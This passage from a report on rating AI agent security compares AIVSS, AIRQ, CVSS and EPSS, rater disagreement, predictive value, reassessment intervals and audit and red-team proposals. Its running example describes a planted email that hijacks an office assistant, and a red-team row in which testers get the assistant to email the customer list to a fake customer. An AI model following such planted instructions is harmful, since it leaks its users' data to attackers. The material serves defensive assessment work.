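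The finding that 83% of the credit for defences lacks publicly verifiable evidence is more useful to a buyer, because it gives the company a reason to ask for test results before relying on a vendor's description. A vendor may have good controls that outsiders cannot inspect, so the figure is not a failure rate. The study also found that 37% of agents scored well on logging but poorly on the defences that prevent or limit harm.

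Neelou and colleagues scored the products from public evidence, without attacking them. A series of AI systems collected the evidence, calculated the scores and checked them, and people reviewed flagged results and approved the final set. Products that researchers have studied closely can look worse, because published attacks add penalties while a lack of research adds none. Neelou and colleagues warn buyers to treat a product with a clean record as unexamined, not safe.

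AIRQ's three lead authors all work for Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. They describe AIRQ as independent and vendor-neutral, but their employer benefits when buyers worry about agents' defences, and they advise buyers to demand red-team results. Outsiders can at least check the calculations, because the formulas and weights are published. Polyakov was also a founding member of AIVSS, and Huang, who leads AIVSS, contributed to AIRQ, so agreement between AIRQ and AIVSS would not be independent confirmation.

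### Rating a flaw and rating a deployment

The difference between the two methods matters when the company fixes a flaw. Suppose the developer retrains the model and the planted email stops working. The company can close that finding in AIVSS, but the assistant still reads strangers' mail, searches private files and sends messages, so its attack surface and blast radius are unchanged. A differently worded email may still succeed, and testers would then score it as a new flaw.

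If the company instead removes the assistant's ability to send email, it reduces the blast radius for every attack, including those that testers haven't found. To reflect this in AIVSS, the company would have to rescore each finding that involved sending email separately, using a lower CVSS score, a lower tools factor or a stronger mitigation.

AIRQ comes closer to rating a deployment, but it normally scores the product with its default settings. If a vendor ships the assistant with approval switched on and the company switches it off, the published score stays the same. Neelou and colleagues therefore recommend scoring an agent twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer has configured it. For the office assistant, the second assessment should use the employee's actual permissions and the company's safeguards, and include AIVSS scores for the individual flaws that testers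 find.

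## How far can an assessment of an agent be trusted?

A company that scores the planted-email flaw at 8.9 can rely on that score only if another competent assessor would give a similar one and if flaws with high scores cause more trouble than flaws with low ones. The assistant must also have changed little since the assessment, and the assessor must have had no reason to distort the result. Researchers have studied for years whether scores for ordinary software are consistent and predict trouble, but they have barely begun to do so for agents.

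### Disagreement about ordinary software flaws

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to each score four common flaws from written descriptions, using version 3.1. The researchers focused on three questions that experienced users had called difficult: where the attack comes from, whether a user has to do something first, and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

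On the last question, people split roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws tested. The agreement coefficient was between 0.04 and 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement. When asked about a malicious PDF that exploits a flaw in a reader program, about 60% called it a local attack, and 40% called it a network attack because the file might arrive by email. For hostile code that runs when somebody visits a web page, 58% said a user had to act first, and the others did not count the visit as an action.

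The planted email raises the same difficulty, because the employee asks the assistant to deal with the mail but does nothing with the malicious message in particular. CVSS version 4.0, which AIVSS uses, no longer scores spreading damage in that form, but it still scores whether a user has to act.

People also changed their own scores over time. Nine months later, 59 participants rescored two of the flaws they had scored before, and 68% changed the severity of at least one. In total, they changed 51 of 118 severity ratings, or 43%. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documentation while scoring were more accurate, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

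These rates probably overstate everyday disagreement, because the researchers chose contentious questions and assessors usually know more about a flaw than a short description provides. Still, Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier study by Holm and Afridi in which 384 participants rated mostly randomly chosen flaws, and 38% of the ratings differed in severity from those in the US government database.

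AIVSS reduces the effect of such disagreements. For the office assistant, a two-point difference in the CVSS score changes the AIVSS score by only about 0.7, because most of the weight is on the agent. But assessors can also disagree about the ten agent factors and the strength of the safeguards.

### Consistency in scoring agents

At least one study of AIVSS has measured how often raters agree. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf, and scored them with AIVSS. They then asked eight independent experts to rate threats for comparison. Pairs of experts chose the same severity band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of the 120 expert ratings matched the researchers' own band.

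This result is much better than those of the CVSS studies, but a band is a coarse measure. Only eight of the 48 threats reached High in any version of the system. Two people who each randomly rated one threat in six as High would agree 72% of the time on whether a threat was High. The study also covered only one protocol, so it is a weak guide to how two consultants would score an office assistant from scratch.

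We found no comparable study of AIRQ. Adversa AI accepts that two raters may give the same agent different base scores, and calls the variation "bounded but real" without giving a figure. It also says its automated scoring process produces extremely close base scores from the same evidence.

A test of a maturity model suggests that this condition matters a great deal. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates an agent from 0 to 7 "stripes". Language models judged 30 public agent projects by reading selected code and documents. When a second panel of judges read the same files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In an earlier comparison, where the panel and most of the file selections changed, only 11 of 22 levels matched, which is no better than chance. The judges also agreed poorly on whether an agent keeps untrusted input separate, the safeguard most relevant to a planted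 email.

Two assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) rated 30 safeguards from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 60% of the safeguards and differed by more than one level on only one. Most disagreements were about safeguards that were documented but not shown to be in force. A one-level difference can change the severity rating. In AIVSS, rating safeguards "strong" instead of "partial" lowers the office assistant's score from 7.4 (High) to 6.0 (Medium).

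A company can easily check how consistent its scoring is by having two people score an agent separately before they discuss it. The company should keep both sets of scores. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes a scoring exercise with a panel of raters, but nobody could calculate how closely the raters agreed afterwards because their individual scores were no longer available.

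### Do high scores come before real attacks?

A CVSS base score measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) complained that companies were using a mixture of expert opinion, severity scores and incomplete data to choose which flaws to fix. They built a model to estimate the chance that attackers would exploit a flaw within a year of its disclosure. The current EPSS estimates the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days and updates it daily, using information such as the flaw's age and whether exploit code is public. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which covers a later version of the model, reports that earlier studies had repeatedly found that CVSS does not adequately capture what drives exploitation.

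Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared the two systems as a busy security team might use them. They selected the top 5% of flaws under each system, using scores from 30 days after each flaw was published, and counted how many entered the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in the next 180 days. The last column shows how many a random 5% would catch on average.

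| Flaws published | Number of flaws | Later in the catalogue | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| January 1 to March 31, 2026 | 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

EPSS was clearly better than CVSS in 2025, but the 2026 numbers are too small to show which is better. In 2025, 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list went to flaws tied at 9.8, so the tie-breaking rule determined most of the list. Even the best possible choice among those flaws would have caught only nine of the 40. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue were on neither list.

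*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is more critical of EPSS. It compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws and found almost no agreement between them. Fewer than 20% of the flaws known to have been exploited had reached an EPSS probability of 50% beforehand. This is compatible with the other 2025 result, because exploitation is so rare that a flaw with a 5% chance of it can rank near the top. EPSS can therefore help a company decide what to repair first, but a company that waits for a probability of 50% will usually act too late.

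AIVSS has inherited some of these weaknesses. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples score between 9.2 and 10.0, so a company with hundreds of findings could have many with nearly the same score. The threat multiplier is the only input that reflects real attacks, and it barely distinguishes a flaw that criminals already exploit from one that researchers have demonstrated. For the planted email, the two scores differ by less than 0.1 points.

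### What would test the scores of agents

Aviv and colleagues built working attacks that covered all eight threats they rated High. These attacks show that those threats are real, but not whether the 40 lower-rated threats are harder to carry out or less harmful.

To repeat the CVSS test for agents, researchers would need dated scores for many deployments and a record of what later happened to each one. A public catalogue of incidents would supply only part of this, because it leaves out agents that had no incident. They would also need to know how many outside emails or web pages each agent reads, since an agent that no outsider can reach may stay safe whatever its score. Gekker and colleagues call for research on whether organisations that score well have fewer security incidents.

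Insurers are a promising source of evidence on whether assessments predict losses. They can record an assessment when they sell a policy, and they know which customers later claim. But claims omit losses below the deductible and events the policy excludes. An insurer that covers only certified agents also cannot tell whether uncertified ones do worse.

The test would need many agents. Suppose 2% of agents with good scores suffer an incident in a year, and 4% of those with poor scores do. With 500 agents in each group, the expected result is 10 incidents in the first and 20 in the second. A gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in twenty even if the scores were unrelated to incidents, so following a thousand agents for a year would not settle the question. Researchers would also have to record repairs, because if a company fixes its agent after a poor score and no incident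 follows, a useful warning looks like a false alarm.

A faster test would be to attack a sample of scored agents, putting the same effort into each, and see whether those with worse scores fail more often. The 100 products in the AIRQ study would be suitable because the study included no attacks. This would show whether the scores predict weakness, but not which agents criminals will choose.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

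An assessment describes one set-up on one date. A survey by Kim and colleagues shows how each increase in an agent's flexibility, such as a wider choice of tools or a memory that lasts between sessions, gives attackers more ways in. However, some parts of an assessment stay valid longer than others.

| Change to the office assistant | What the company should check again | What probably still holds |
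|---|---|---|
| A web-browsing tool | Routes in and out, and all attack tests | The list of older permissions |
| A new version of the model | Attack success rates, and how often it misreads requests | Rules enforced by ordinary software |
| Access to payroll files | The blast radius, and which data may leave | The success rate of the old attacks, roughly |
| Memory that lasts between sessions | Tests that ended with the session | Limits on who may receive email |
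| No change, but better attackers | Attack success rates | Permissions and data routes |

The last row is easy to forget, but a better attacker was enough to overturn Claude Opus 5's good result in Anthropic's coding tests.

Scores for ordinary flaws can also change within weeks. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw published on December 19, 2025. A week later it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%. By day 30 they were using a CVSS score of 8.8 from a different provider, and the EPSS probability had risen to 64%. The flaw entered the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in March.

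How often to reassess depends on how often the agent changes. If important changes arrive at random at an average rate r, and the company assesses the agent at intervals of T, the average share of the time that the latest result describes the current agent is

(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

If an agent undergoes one important change a month, a quarterly assessment is up to date only 32% of the time. A weekly assessment would raise this to nearly 90%. Adversa AI says assessments must be refreshed at least quarterly to stay accurate, which seems right for a product whose tools and connections change quickly.

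Continuous checks work best for facts that software can read, such as permissions, approved addresses and whether logging is on. Software can also rerun old attacks after every update, but people still have to look for new ones. Gekker and colleagues therefore propose continuous validation to complement periodic outside audits. For the most sensitive AI developers, they suggest an arrangement used in nuclear power, where the US regulator stations at least two inspectors full-time at each operating site. An office assistant doesn't need that much oversight, but the company could easily block new permissions until somebody has updated the assessment.

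### Who does the scoring, and who benefits

An assessor who cannot inspect a safeguard has to infer that it exists or believe the vendor. Adversa AI has high confidence in its scores for isolation and monitoring but low confidence in its scores for input and output guardrails, because those scores often rest on inference or vendors' claims. In the office assistant, the input guardrail is supposed to catch the planted paragraph, and the output guardrail is supposed to catch the customer list. Adversa AI also acknowledges that limiting the credit it gives for unverified claims penalises closed products with strong defences.

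Refusing every score from an interested party is not practical either. Microsoft's security team, for example, scores the flaws in Microsoft's products. In the comparison by Martinuz and Ceravolo, most of the CVSS scores used came from providers other than the government database, and these can include a product's own maker. When the researchers removed those scores, CVSS caught one exploited flaw in 2025 instead of five, and none in 2026 instead of four. Often there was no independent score to replace the one removed, so rejecting a vendor's score may leave a flaw unscored.

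A buyer should be more sceptical of conclusions that serve the assessor's own interests, such as reassurance from the agent's vendor or alarm from a company that sells protection.

Results from different frameworks may also rely on the same evidence. AIRQ accepts an AIUC-1 certificate as support for a high defence score, and OWASP published a mapping between AIVSS and AIUC-1 alongside version 0.8. A product could therefore do well in two or three frameworks based on one set of tests.

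People also adjust their answers to get the score they want. One participant in the study by Wunder and colleagues admitted choosing "physical" as the attack route to get a low score. The temptation grows when a contract or regulation sets a pass mark. Suppose a customer requires every AIVSS score to be below 7. Cutting the office assistant's autonomy, tools and memory would be a real improvement but would not be enough to pass. Declaring its existing safeguards "strong" would be enough, even though nothing about the assistant had changed. A customer can reduce this problem by asking for the inputs and test results as well as the score.

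### Proposals for audits and red-teaming

Gekker and colleagues want auditors to test whether safeguards work, not just read the documents that describe them. A standard protocol would set out the technical tests, interview questions, sampling method and form of the report, so that another auditor could repeat the work. They recommend rotating assessors, outside reviews of audit quality and a government right to make spot checks. They also recommend separating audits from advice, much as US law restricts financial auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit.

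That separation would require changes at AIUC, which helps vendors prepare for its own certificate. Gekker and colleagues also say that a company should not be able to use trade secrets as a reason to narrow an audit of a high-risk system. Using auditors with security clearance and limiting who sees each finding could protect the secrets instead.

Under their proposals for red-teaming, a specification would define the kind of adversary, from a persistent criminal group to a well-funded state, and set the team's size, skills, time and starting access accordingly. To imitate a state, testers might begin with an insider's login, physical access to the building and full knowledge of the system. Gekker and colleagues say no commercial service can fully simulate such an attacker, and they warn that companies often give red teams too few resources, forbid realistic attacks or fail to ensure that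 problems are fixed. The specification should therefore also cover who fixes each problem and when the testers try again.

These plans are mainly for AI developers that hold valuable models, but a small company can use the same structure. For the office assistant, the adversary could be a stranger who knows which product the company uses, can practise on a copy and can send up to 200 emails. The contract would list the harmful actions that count as a successful attack, let the testers adapt to the safeguards and require a second test after repairs. Without these details, the assistant could pass a red-team test that consisted of only ten old attacks.

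Some of the authors have commercial ties to Irregular, which is a reason to examine the cost of these proposals. The ties give little reason to doubt the case for independence, because auditor rotation and a ban on combining audits with advice would also restrict audit firms like Irregular.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Suppose the company says that the office assistant can email only approved recipients. Three kinds of assessment could test this claim.

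| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Possible result for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The intended policy, and who is responsible for it | Whether the safeguard exists or works | The manager says that the list is in force |
| Configuration scan | The settings, permissions and versions in place that day | How the model behaves, or whether people read approval requests | The list is on, and takes its addresses from the customer records |
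| Live red-teaming | That a particular attack works, and how much damage it does | That no other attack works | Testers make the assistant add a fake customer, then email the customer list to that address |

A questionnaire is cheap and can reveal agents that the security team didn't know about, which a scan of known systems would miss. But its answers are limited by what the respondent knows.

A scan is more reliable when ordinary software enforces the rule, because the rule then gives the same result every time, but the scan still has to cover the right files. In the test by Naik and colleagues, the levels of 12 of the 30 projects remained undecided because the judges had not seen material that the projects contained. Their model never awards more than two of the seven stripes based on code and documents alone. This cap is a design choice, not a measurement, but it is sensible because finding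 an approval step in code doesn't show that the step stops anything.

A successful red-team attack is the strongest evidence of the three, because it shows that the attack works. A failed attack is much weaker evidence. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below about 1% (the general rule is 3 divided by the number of attempts). The rule doesn't cover kinds of attack the testers never tried, or a group of agents if they attacked only one.

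Some tools combine these methods. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner for payment agents that reads the set-up, compares the settings of the different parties and then runs suitable attacks. They tested it only on their own test system, so its performance elsewhere is unknown. For the office assistant, a reasonable combination would be a single questionnaire, a daily scan, and red-teaming before launch and after any change that opens a new route for data.

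### When a rough score is good enough

Many people use these scores despite knowing about their problems. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 85% found CVSS inconsistent but 80% still found it useful. One participant compared it to democracy, calling it "the worst system available, except for all the other systems ever tried". A company with 200 findings has to decide which to fix first, and a score gives its engineers, managers and suppliers a common way to discuss the order.

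This defence works when the differences between scores are larger than the disagreement between assessors. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. Two flaws whose true scores differ by 1.5 points will then appear in the right order 98% of the time. That falls to 76% for a difference of 0.5 points and 56% for a difference of 0.1. The company can therefore repair a flaw scored 9.5 before one scored 7.0 with some confidence, but it should choose between a 9.4 and a 9.3 on other grounds, such as which repair is cheaper or which flaw criminals already exploit.

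Random errors also matter less than shared ones. If every assessor uses a formula that undervalues the same safeguard, they will all produce the same wrong ranking. Consistent scoring therefore helps only if the score is related to actual harm. CVSS scores seem to be weakly related to it, and the relationship is largely untested for AIVSS and AIRQ.

Ordering repairs is also easier than deciding whether to use an agent at all. Putting two repairs in the wrong order delays the more serious one by a few weeks. But if the company treats a score of 6.0 as permission to let the office assistant send email without approval, the security of the customer list depends on a safeguard rating that two assessors might well dispute. For that decision, the company should test whether an attacker can extract the list.
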